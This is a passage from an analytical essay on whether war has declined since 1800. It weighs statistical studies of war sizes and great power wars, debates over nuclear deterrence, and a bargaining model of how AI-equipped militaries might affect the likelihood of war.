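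*The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) had already shown how much such errors can matter. It replied to a study that used Correlates of War data and found a roughly constant risk of dying in battle since 1816. Using revised death tolls for 1900 to 2002, it found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War.

Project Mars is better for studying war in general, but its start date and coverage can also favour a finding of decline. It starts in 1800, so it includes the Napoleonic Wars, which make the period before 1950 look worse. Spagat and colleagues think it should start even earlier and include the French Revolutionary Wars and the Seven Years' War. A sceptic could reply that starting just before any burst of violence favours the conclusion that war has declined. The database also leaves out purely guerrilla wars. If some fighting moved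 from conventional battles to insurgencies after 1950, counting only conventional wars would overstate the decline, though Spagat and colleagues know of no purely unconventional war deadly enough to be among the ten largest.

Any history of violence should count colonial wars, but their decline is weak evidence that great powers have become more reluctant to fight each other. Colonial wars became less common partly because empires had already conquered most of the territory they wanted, and later because the empires broke up.

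### Deaths, or deaths per person?

According to Spagat and colleagues, wars killed almost 1.5 times as many soldiers per year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but less than half as large a share of the world's population. Both figures come from Project Mars, so whether war became more or less deadly between those periods depends only on whether we divide by population.

The argument for dividing war deaths by population is that the result approximates a person's chance of dying in a war. We compare murder across countries in the same way. India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador in 2018, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth as high, so we consider El Salvador the more dangerous country. The argument against dividing is that every death matters equally, however many other people are alive. Fagan and colleagues cite Cirillo and Taleb among those who think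 we should not be satisfied with a fall in the share of people killed if the number of deaths stays high or grows.

Measuring war deaths per person also raises a statistical objection. The world's population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to 6 billion in 2000, so if wars had kept killing the same number of people, deaths per person would have fallen by more than 80 percent. A decline in deaths per person is therefore compatible with Clauset's unchanging process. Dividing by population can also create or hide breaks in the data. When Fagan and colleagues scaled the Correlates of War data by population, they found two breaks in the 1950s instead of one in 1946, and they suspect that rapid population growth produced the extra one.

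Someone could still argue that a larger population should produce more war. Richardson built a theoretical model in which the number of wars grows with population to the power of 0.57, so doubling the population would mean about 48 percent more wars. He observed a slight fall instead, and called this "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that people had become less warlike since 1829.

Adjusting for population makes the most difference for large wars. Without the adjustment, Spagat and colleagues can reject the hypothesis of no change only when they include wars with fewer than several thousand soldiers killed. When they adjust, they can reject it even if they count only wars that killed more than 2.7 per 100,000 people, equivalent to about 200,000 deaths in today's population. At a looser standard of significance, they can raise that threshold to the equivalent of about 800,000 deaths.

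War deaths per person are the better measure of how safe people are, but numbers not adjusted for population seem more relevant to the claim that a technology restrains governments. A government has no obvious reason to become more willing to attack a rival because a third country's population has doubled.

### Soldiers who would once have died

Tanisha Fazal argues that better medicine saves soldiers who would once have died. If so, deaths could fall without any reduction in fighting.

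The size formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. With Clauset's exponent, halving the deaths in every war would leave about 31 percent fewer wars above any given size. In Project Mars, wars above the median size were 29 percent less common after 1950 than the earlier rate predicts, so medicine could explain that whole decline if it had halved deaths in every war. It would explain much less of the 40 percent fall in wars of all sizes, because only wars that would otherwise have killed fewer than 1,000 people would drop below the database's minimum of 500 deaths.

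Medicine probably has not improved that much everywhere. Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, at least for fairly rich countries, but say it explains part of the decline rather than refuting it. They compare it to the fall in deaths during childbirth, which is no less real because medicine caused it. They also point out that battle deaths exclude deaths from disease, which killed more American military personnel than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. Including disease deaths would make the decline look steeper.

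Their reply defends the claim that war kills fewer people, but not the claim that governments have become less willing to fight, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve. Better hospitals would lower a war's death toll even if the decisions that led to the war were the same.

### The return of war between states

The Project Mars data end in 2011, and the Correlates of War data end in 2007. The latest figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*), which published its count for 2025 in 2026. It recorded eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. They included conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths in the world.

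Other kinds of conflict increased too. Uppsala University recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, also the most since 1946. Thirteen of them caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths during the year, the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people.

The eight conflicts were counted using a lower threshold than the older catalogues use for wars. According to Apollon, the list of conflicts since 1946 includes any that kill more than about 25 people in a year, while the Correlates of War project requires 1,000 battle deaths. The count also isn't adjusted for the growth in the number of states, an adjustment Braumoeller thought essential when comparing periods. The count is worrying, but it can't be added directly to either side's data.

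The war in Ukraine, the deadliest in Europe since 1945, appears to be the only interstate war since 2003 that is large by Clauset's definition. We would expect about 2.9 such wars from 2004 to 2025 at the rate for his whole period, and about 1.7 at the lower rate since 1940. Exactly one such war is roughly twice as probable at the lower rate, so the past two decades fit a decline in large interstate wars slightly better than they fit no change.

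The war is stronger evidence against the idea that the very largest wars have become rarer. Including it, at least five wars have killed more than 100,000 soldiers each in the 75 years since 1950, which is almost exactly the rate from 1800 to 1950.

Spagat and colleagues also worked out how new wars could affect their results by 2031. The decline in wars in the top quarter of historical sizes would become statistically significant unless at least four wars from 2012 onwards reached that size. They thought the war in Ukraine had almost certainly done so by March 2023. Sudan's civil war might be another, depending on whether Lyall's rules would class it as conventional. For wars of all sizes, they thought new wars were very unlikely to overturn the decline.

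Clauset's supporters can fairly say that a quiet period ended much as we would expect if the process that produces wars had not changed. But the earlier decline could still have been real even if war has increased since 2022. Spagat and colleagues cautiously predicted that the next few decades would look more like 1951 to 2011 than like 1800 to 1950. Several more years like 2025 would be evidence against that prediction, but much weaker evidence against their finding that wars became rarer after 1950.

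## Does the record look different for wars between great powers?

The dispute about fat-tailed war sizes mostly concerns all wars between states, sorted by death toll, while the claims about AI concern the much smaller group of wars between great powers. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s is one of the few wars since 1940 that Clauset counts as large, but no great power fought on either side. France and Austria were both great powers when they fought in 1859, but Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, a chapter that reprints Jack Levy's list of wars since 1495, puts the great power deaths in that war at about 20,000, which is below Clauset's threshold for a large war.

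Tanisha Fazal's 2025 review, *Is War in Decline?*, concludes that great power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily done so.

### Five centuries of great power wars

In 1991, Levy reported an estimate that a 44-year peace among the great powers, such as the one from 1945 to 1989, had a probability of about .005 given the experience of the past five centuries. Siverson and Ward, who quote this figure, describe it as based on a Poisson process. If so, we can work backwards to the onset rate λ:

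- e^(−44λ) = 0.005, so λ = 0.12 wars per year, or one war about every eight years.

This fits Levy's data, which leave out conflicts that averaged fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year. The list that Goldstein reprints has 64 such wars from 1495 to 1975, or one every 7.5 years. But they are very unevenly spread:

| Wars beginning in | Great power wars | Excluding wars against the Ottoman Empire | Average years per great power war |
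|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The five-century average mostly reflects a period when great powers fought almost constantly. Goldstein counts only three years of peace among them between 1511 and 1606. By contrast, the list has eight great power wars from 1816 to 1945, or one every 16 years. At that rate, the probability of 44 years without such a war is about 0.07, more than ten times Levy's figure.

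Levy's list also includes the Korean War, so by its count the 44 years after 1945 included a great power war. The probability of *at most one* war in 44 years is 0.03 at the five-century rate and 0.25 at the 1816 to 1945 rate. At the later rate, having only one such war by 1989 was not especially surprising.

### Counting pairs of powers

Siverson and Ward made a different objection, that scholars had studied wars while neglecting periods of peace. They therefore counted the years of peace between each pair of major powers from 1816 to 2000 and found 2,660. They dated the long peace from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, so they then counted every unbroken 42-year stretch of peace between a pair. Stretches could overlap, so the 103 years of peace between the United States and Britain contained 62 of them.

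The total was 881, or about a third of the joint years of peace. One entry is clearly a mistake, since it gives Britain and Japan 40 such stretches between 1991 and 2000, but removing it lowers the share only to 32 percent. Siverson and Ward conclude that 42 years of peace between two major powers is not especially rare.

Many of these pairs were friends, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, but serious rivals could also avoid war for a long time before nuclear weapons existed. Siverson and Ward give the example of Britain and France, which did not fight each other from 1816 to 1940. The two countries had arms races from 1840 to 1866 and from 1884 to 1904. In the mid-nineteenth century, the British government feared a French invasion enough to build many coastal forts, and a colonial dispute at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, later brought the countries close to war.

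This answers the objection about friendly pairs, but one pair is much more likely to stay at peace than all pairs are at once. If each of ten pairs independently had a 90 percent chance of avoiding war for 42 years, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be only 35 percent. Some of the 881 stretches also come from the Cold War, so the long peace is part of the evidence that long peaces are common.

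Siverson and Ward's point about the *number* of pairs is more persuasive. A group of *n* powers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the eight major powers before the First World War formed 28 pairs, while the four in 1947 formed only six. On average there were 19.9 pairs from 1871 to 1913 and 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. If every pair is a chance for war, the earlier period had many more chances. They therefore think the earlier peace was more remarkable, though it included the Russo-Japanese War, just as the later one included the Korean War.

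They also add up the months that pairs of major powers spent at war, which come to 78 from 1816 to 1913 and 99 from 1947 to 2000. These totals make the long peace look more warlike than the nineteenth century, but all 99 months come from the Korean War, which they count once for each of China's three major power opponents.

### How unlikely is the peace since 1945?

The list of major power wars in Siverson and Ward allows a direct test. Nine of its ten wars began between 1816 and 1945, a period of 130 years, so the rate was one every 14.4 years. If that rate had continued, we would expect about 5.6 wars in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, but there has been at most one. The table gives the probability of such a peaceful record under several ways of counting:

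| Wars counted from 1816 to 1945 | Record since then | Probability if we know the earlier rate exactly | Probability if the earlier rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | None in the 73 years since 1953 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| All nine | At most one in 81 years | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| All nine, with Korea not counted as a great power war | None in 81 years | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| The two world wars only | None in 81 years | 0.29 | 0.38 |

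The first column of probabilities implies too much certainty, because nine wars are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The last column avoids this problem. If the rate never changed, each war was equally likely to begin in any of the 211 years from 1816 to 2026. The chance that a given war began in the first 130 years is 130/211, or 62 percent, and the chance that all nine did is about 1 percent.

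Most of these results are evidence of a change, but the last row shows that the result depends heavily on which wars are counted. The nine include two border clashes between Japan and the Soviet Union as well as both world wars. If the question is only whether AI might prevent a third world war, there are just two earlier cases, and eighty years without another is quite likely even if the risk hasn't changed. Bear Braumoeller told Popular Science that really big wars happen once or twice a century, and that we would need another 70 to 75 years without one to be confident that their rate had fallen.

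The peace since 1945 is less surprising after adjusting for the number of pairs of major powers. A "pair-year" is one pair of major powers coexisting for one year. Based on the powers' entry and exit dates, there were about 2,085 pair-years from 1816 to 1945, with one war per 232 pair-years. There have been about 1,190 since 1945 if Germany and Japan count as major powers again from 1991, as they do in the Correlates of War list. At the earlier rate, the chance of at most one war in that time is 4 percent. If we leave Germany and Japan out after 1945, there have been only 794 pair-years and the chance is 14 percent. The 14 percent figure seems more informative, since most of the pairs that Germany and Japan add are between allies.

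### Wars that come in bunches

These calculations assume that wars start independently of each other, but great power wars tend to cluster in time. Four of the nine took place between 1853 and 1871, and three began in 1938 or 1939. Levy's *War in the modern great power system* (2014, first published in 1983) found that war is most likely when another war is already under way. The effect disappeared once the first war ended, and Levy found no evidence that states became more reluctant to fight after a war.

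Two wars are weaker evidence about the underlying rate if one made the other more likely. If we count the wars of Italian and German unification in 1859, 1866 and 1870 as one episode, and the three wars that began in 1938 and 1939 as another, the nine wars become five episodes. The probability of at most one in 81 years then rises from 0.02 to 0.18. This grouping is debatable, because governments made a separate decision to fight each time, but it shows that the result is sensitive to how we count wars.

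A regular cycle, if it were real and still in force, would make the 81 years since 1945 *more* surprising than the Poisson calculation suggests. Goldstein finds that the severity of great power wars has peaked about every fifty years since 1495, although the Second World War came much too early to fit the pattern. The longest of his ten cycles lasted 65 years. However, he suggested that a new era may have begun around 1945, in which great power wars would be fewer, shorter and more severe.

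The result also depends on the starting date. The 0.006 in the first row is calculated from 1953 because that is when the peace began. If we scatter ten wars at random over 211 years, they leave eleven gaps, including those at each end. Any particular gap has about a 1.4 percent chance of lasting at least 73 years, but the chance that at least one gap lasts that long is about 16 percent. A test that starts in 1945 for reasons unrelated to the peace that followed doesn't need this correction, but it has to include the Korean War.

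### Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine

World Politics Review says that no two great powers have fought each other directly since 1945, which assumes that China was not yet a great power in 1950. When we allow for uncertainty about the earlier rate, the probability of the postwar record is 0.06 if the Korean War counts as a great power war and 0.01 if it doesn't. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 0.05, so whether the decline counts as significant can depend on whether China is classed as a great power in 1950.

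Earlier wars raise similar problems. Siverson and Ward include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, but Levy does not, because he counts Japan as a great power only from 1905. He does include the Russian Civil War, in which American, British, French and Japanese forces intervened. Siverson and Ward say that the United States and the Soviet Union have never fought a war, but Levy counts both as participants in the Russian Civil War.

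A great power that is only indirectly involved in a war does not count as fighting in it. Levy's list includes the United States as the only great power in the Vietnam War, even though the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam. By the same rule, the war in Ukraine is not a great power war, because Russia is fighting but the United States, Britain and France have supplied weapons, money and intelligence without openly sending their own forces into battle. The war therefore does not change any of the calculations above.

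This rule makes sense for studying whether great powers avoid fighting each other directly. They often go to some trouble to do so, and governments take seriously the difference between arming one side and joining it. But the rule can be hard to apply when participation is secret. Soviet pilots flew against American aircraft in Korea, yet neither list includes the Soviet Union as a participant. Under this rule, a technology could also be credited with preserving great power peace while the great powers fought larger and deadlier wars through proxies.

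### A decline that began before 1945

These tests all compare the years after 1945 with a single earlier rate, but the table of Levy's wars suggests the rate was already falling. Azar Gat, who studies the history of war, points out in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Is War Declining?* that the three longest periods of peace between great powers have all come since 1815: 1815 to 1854, 1871 to 1914, and 1945 to the present. The first two ended decades before anyone had nuclear weapons. Gat does not count the Korean War or the Russo-Japanese War. On Levy's list, the longest gap between great power wars before 1815 was only 15 years, from 1763 to 1778.

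*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper by Spagat and colleagues, tests this idea using Levy's data on Western Europe, extended to the present. It compares the hypothesis that great power wars kept beginning at the same rate with the hypothesis that they began less often over time. It finds a sustained decline that started well before 1945, which challenges the view that nuclear deterrence alone explains the peace since then.

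If the earlier decline in great power wars continued, the postwar record needs no special explanation. The number of these wars on Levy's list roughly halved each century, from 17 in the seventeenth to ten in the eighteenth and five in the nineteenth. If it had halved again, to 2.5 per century, we would expect about two wars in the 81 years since 1945, and the probability of at most one would be about 40 percent.

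The period from 1914 to 1945 is a problem for this argument. Levy's list has four great power wars in those 32 years, including the two deadliest in the data. A forecast made in 1913 from the nineteenth-century trend would have been badly wrong. The long decline may have resumed after 1945, or it may have ended and something new may have brought the peace that followed.

The working paper's result also may not apply to the great powers most likely to fight today. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* calls the decline "localized" and warns against generalizing from it. France and Germany may have stopped fighting for reasons such as European integration or both now being democracies, which have little to do with relations between the United States and China. For rivals without such ties, the case that something has kept the peace depends more on the period after 1945, when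 the leading powers also had nuclear weapons.

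## Did nuclear weapons keep the great powers at peace?

Governments have had nuclear weapons for 81 years, and scholars still disagree about whether they have prevented a single great power war.

### How nuclear weapons could prevent a war

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), argued that nuclear weapons were new mainly because they could devastate a country before its army was defeated. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could have exterminated its population without atomic bombs, though slowly. But in both world wars an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to that army's country, so a government confident of victory could expect to escape the worst. With nuclear weapons, each side can destroy the other's cities while both armies are still intact, so winning no longer protects a country from that harm.

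Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can outweigh the gain from attacking. If a government considers losing its main cities a thousand times as bad as the conquest would be good, a 0.1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) used this kind of reasoning in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* to argue that governments are careful when war could do them great damage. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 because they expected an easy victory, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious over Cuba in 1962. Waltz added that a country with a nuclear deterrent doesn't need to conquer territory as a buffer, which removes one motive for war. He welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. But he ranked nuclear weapons second among the causes of the peace, after the division of the world between two dominant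 powers, which could judge each other's strength more easily than several shifting alliances could.

Schelling saw that deterrence fails if the weapons are vulnerable to attack. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but the faster one may survive, so each has a reason to shoot first. Deterrence therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Scott Sagan, in a later book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, doubted that governments would reliably meet this condition. He added two more conditions: a nuclear state must not start a preventive war while its rival is still building a bomb, and nobody may launch a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expected governments to meet all three because it is in their interest. Sagan replied that military organisations run the weapons and have their own routines and interests.

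One of his examples concerns missile submarines, usually considered the safest part of a nuclear arsenal. In the early 1970s the American navy tapped an undersea cable that carried unencrypted messages to a Soviet submarine base. The navy found the cable easily because a Soviet sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there. The United States learned the submarines' patrol plans and kept an attack submarine behind each one in the Pacific. It never used this advantage to attack. Other Soviet missiles may have deterred it, or it may never have wanted a war.

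### Would there have been a war without them?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that nuclear weapons did not prevent a third world war, because there would not have been one without them. In his view, the leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union, the only powers able to start another, were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest, and both governments feared that a small war would grow.

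Mueller argued that even if the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising out of reach and wearing the Soviet Union down, as it had Germany and Japan. Stalin had seen what American industry could do, because it had supplied his own forces with 409,526 trucks and with more combat vehicles than Germany had in 1939. Mueller compared conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor and nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth. The higher jump is more frightening, he argued, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

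One objection to Mueller's argument is that the memory of the First World War didn't prevent the Second. He answers that it did restrain Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and that the war came from countries that wanted more territory. But he also says that the governments that started both world wars expected to avoid a long war of attrition. If so, the prospect of a long conventional war may fail to deter leaders who persuade themselves that they can avoid one. An essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* argues that the effects of nuclear weapons were so certain that leaders were less tempted to gamble on a clever plan.

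Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons might help keep the peace in unusual circumstances, such as when a country has a lucky, aggressive leader like Hitler or is terrified of losing an arms race. He called this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. That is a large concession if war sizes are fat-tailed, because unlikely calamities then account for most of the expected deaths.

Thirty years later, in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller called nuclear strategy's central claim a "grand counterfactual". The American Academy essay describes Mueller's own view the same way, since nobody can prove that conventional weapons would have been enough to keep the peace.

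### Comparing pairs of states

Political scientists can't rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so they have compared pairs of states that have them with pairs that do not. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus (2009) studied all pairs of states in the international system and distinguished low-level disputes from wars. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more prone to both. When both states had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but he also found signs of more risk-taking in smaller disputes.

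Earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found that this result did not hold under methods Bell and Miller considered more suitable, including controls for each pair's past conflicts. Such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and they had neither more nor fewer low-level conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after they get the bomb, but not more war.

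The 2.7 million figure is not believable. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) count 1,115 pair-years from 1954 to 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. Major powers fought one war per 232 pair-years before 1945. If nuclear weapons made war 2.7 million times rarer than that, we would expect one war every 626 million pair-years, and the chance of one by 2010 would be about two in a million. But in 1999 India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War, which killed more than 1,000 people. Regression models often produce enormous figures like this when one group contains hardly any wars, because almost any very low risk fits the data equally well.

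Bell and Miller's result does not rule out an effect from nuclear weapons. If these pairs would have fought once every 500 pair-years without nuclear weapons, we would expect only 2.2 wars, and chance alone would produce none 11 percent of the time. Even a perfect deterrent's effect would then not be statistically significant by the usual test.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which pairs to compare. Bailo and Goldsmith scored the conflict in each pair each year from the level of hostility and the number of battle deaths, with zero for no militarised dispute:

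| States with nuclear weapons | Number of pairs | Pair-years, 1954–2010 | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs show far more conflict in this table only because most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about, and because countries with dangerous rivals are more likely to want the bomb. The nuclear pairs also include allies such as Britain and France. Five of the 44 nuclear pairs, all involving India, Pakistan, China, the United States or the Soviet Union and its successor Russia, account for about 86 percent of the conflict in the last row, so the study's more than a thousand pair-years mostly tell us about a few rivalries.

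Kyungwon Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2022) re-analysed Bell and Miller's data with methods that account more fully for differences between pairs of states. It found no reliable evidence that nuclear-armed states were more likely to start disputes, but it did find that other states were less likely to target them. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a shorter account by Suh, suggests that a threat to use nuclear weapons is more credible from a state defending its own territory than from one seizing someone else's. The finding about targeting is better evidence of deterrence than the war data can provide, because disputes are common enough to study. But it does not show how many of the disputes that nuclear weapons may have prevented would have become wars.

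Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think that earlier results were mixed because researchers ignored indirect conflict. When Atwell and Logan included it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. The superpowers' involvement in the Vietnam War fits this pattern, but states with nuclear weapons also tend to have interests in more places, which might also explain the pattern.

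### Smaller wars under a nuclear stalemate

The political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed in the 1960s that nuclear stalemate might make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use conventional force with less fear of escalation. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Robert Jervis doubted that this would hold in practice, because an attacker could never be sure that a small war would not escalate.

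Robert Powell later built a model in which an attacker who uses more force is more likely to win a limited war but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. This trade-off helps a weaker state that cares more about the dispute. Pakistan, for example, can challenge India in Kashmir because the nuclear risk discourages India from responding with its full conventional strength.

Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox on three rivalries by constructing an artificial comparison for each:

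1. Collect 17 to 27 other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict, none with nuclear weapons on both sides.
2. Find the weighted mixture of these pairs that best matches the real rivalry before both states had the bomb.
3. Compare the real rivalry with the mixture afterwards.

Conflict between India and Pakistan after 1990 was higher than in the mixture used for comparison. The test found no such increase between India and China after 1988, or between the United States and North Korea after 2006. So the paradox may hold in some rivalries, but it doesn't hold in all of them.

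The method can't be applied to the rivalries among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, because there are too few data from before they had nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith could only plot those conflicts over time. American conflict with both countries rose soon after 1945 and did not clearly jump again when either one got the bomb. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first test in 1964, then subsided after about two decades. But according to a post on the political science site Good Authority, China's foreign policy arguably became less ambitious once it had the bomb, which would support Waltz's side.

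Studying decisions closely doesn't always settle the matter either. During the Kargil War, India kept its troops on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two explanations. S. Paul Kapur, relying on India's army chief at the time, attributes the decision mainly to concern for world opinion. Šumit Ganguly thinks that explanation is implausible and infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

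### Causes that began together

Several other possible causes of the great power peace appeared within about ten years of the bomb, and each has something it struggles to explain:

| Proposed cause | When it began | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945; 1949 for both superpowers | China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950 |
| Two dominant powers | About 1945 | The peace outlasted the Soviet Union |
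| Memory of the Second World War | 1945 | Memory of the First did not prevent the Second |
| Norm against conquest | UN Charter, 1945 | Most great powers had already renounced war in 1928 |
| Growth of trade | Late 1940s | Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 |
| End of colonial empires | Mostly after 1945 | The superpowers competed for influence in the new states |
| Large permanent alliances | NATO, 1949; Warsaw Pact, 1955 | The alliances of 1914 helped to spread a war |
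| Lessons of the Korean War | 1950–1953 | The superpowers had already avoided war over Berlin in 1948 |

A single history in which all these causes were present can't show how much each contributed. Suppose the chance of a record as peaceful as the one since 1945 is 95 percent on Waltz's view and 80 percent on Mueller's. On one of the counts in the previous section, the chance is 6 percent if nothing changed. The peace then favours either view over no change by a factor of at least 13, but favours Waltz's view over Mueller's by a factor of only 1.2.

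The causes may also have worked together. Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that many American policymakers considered nuclear war winnable before the Korean War and came to accept coexistence during and just after it. If it took both the bomb and a frightening war to make governments careful, it makes little sense to ask how much of the peace each one caused.

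Later events help a little in testing these explanations, because some of the proposed causes weakened. The Soviet Union collapsed, most people who remembered the Second World War died, and Russia became openly dissatisfied with its borders. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States armed Ukraine but kept its own forces out. This is modest evidence against explanations that rely only on memory of the war, contentment or a world with two dominant powers. Mueller could still reply that the prospect of a large conventional war with Russia was frightening enough.

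### Does the timing fit?

If nuclear weapons caused the peace, the change could plausibly have begun in 1945, with the first bombs; in 1949, with the first Soviet test; or in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to retaliate reliably against American cities. The statistical studies of war sizes found possible breaks in 1946, 1950 and 1965. Each is close to a nuclear milestone, but because the theory could fit all three dates, a break at any one of them is weak evidence for it. The studies also covered many wars between countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy.

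Great power war in Western Europe began to decline well before 1945, so something other than nuclear weapons must have caused that decline. They could still help explain why the present peace has outlasted the two long ones before 1914.

The Korean War is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that nuclear weapons kept the great powers at peace. Stalin at least accepted North Korea's attack in 1950, even though the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, and China then entered the war without having any. A plausible defense of deterrence is that Korea mattered too little to the United States for a nuclear threat to be believable. If so, nuclear weapons protect only what a state values very highly.

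### Near misses and survivorship

Sagan describes several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At a base in California, the American air force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody in charge had considered that the Soviets might learn of the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October, air defence headquarters received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When no explosion followed, staff discovered that a radar operator had inserted a training tape.

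Safety measures created dangers too. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling its early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, the explosion would have seemed to confirm an attack. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed nearby, without a nuclear explosion.

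Waltz could take these incidents as evidence that the system tolerates mistakes. Sagan compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, where one person's safe crossing doesn't make the ice any safer for the next. Counting the incidents can't settle the disagreement without an estimate of how likely each one was to lead to war. If 20 serious incidents each had a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, there was still a 36 percent chance that none would, and the survivors would see only 20 incidents that didn't lead to war.

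The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence only against risks of about 4 percent a year or more. Seventy-seven years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been 46 percent, and at 2 percent a year it would have been 21 percent. Even 1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear war in a century. As Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out, a single failure would be enough to prove Sagan right and Waltz wrong.

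Survivorship bias may weaken even this limit. If nuclear war would have killed everyone who could later study the record, every scholar would find a peaceful record, however high the risk had been. A nuclear war would probably have left many survivors, so the effect is smaller. At a risk of 2 percent a year, only 21 percent of possible histories would be peaceful. But if war would have halved the number of people able to study the record, 35 percent of those people across all possible histories would find a peaceful record. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people in this way or simply count histories.

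### What eighty years of debate have settled

Nuclear weapons do not make war between their owners impossible, as the Kargil War showed, and they can't be the whole explanation for the decline of great power war. There is better evidence that they discourage attacks on the states that own them, though it comes mostly from disputes much smaller than a great power war.

It is still unknown whether nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. The best reason to think they might have is that, after Hiroshima, leaders could easily understand what nuclear retaliation would mean. AI may not deter war in the same way, because its military effects may be hard to judge before a war.

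It is also unclear whether nuclear weapons have made people safer. Mueller puts the death toll of the Second World War at about 50 million. If a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, and every world war that deterrence fails to prevent turns nuclear, then nuclear weapons reduce expected deaths only if they prevent more than 95 percent of the world wars that would otherwise happen. Eighty years without a world war can't establish a success rate that high.

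## Would AI-equipped armed forces make attack less attractive?

AI could reduce an attacker's casualties by replacing some soldiers with machines. It could also make an attack less likely to succeed by giving the defender better sensors and more accurate weapons. Political scientists use a simple bargaining model to work out how such changes affect the chance of war.

### Why war usually leaves room for a deal

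War is costly and risky, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, calls the set of such settlements the bargaining range.

Suppose states A and B both want a territory that they could divide, and that each values the whole of it at 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A, so A will accept any share at least that large. Fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B, so B will let A have any share up to *p* + *c*ᴮ. The bargaining range therefore

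- runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ, and its width is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

If *p* is 0.6 and war would do each side damage worth 0.2 of the territory, both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 of the territory than fight. If AI cuts each side's expected damage to 0.1, A insists on at least 0.5 and B concedes at most 0.7, so the range of acceptable deals narrows from 0.4 to 0.2.

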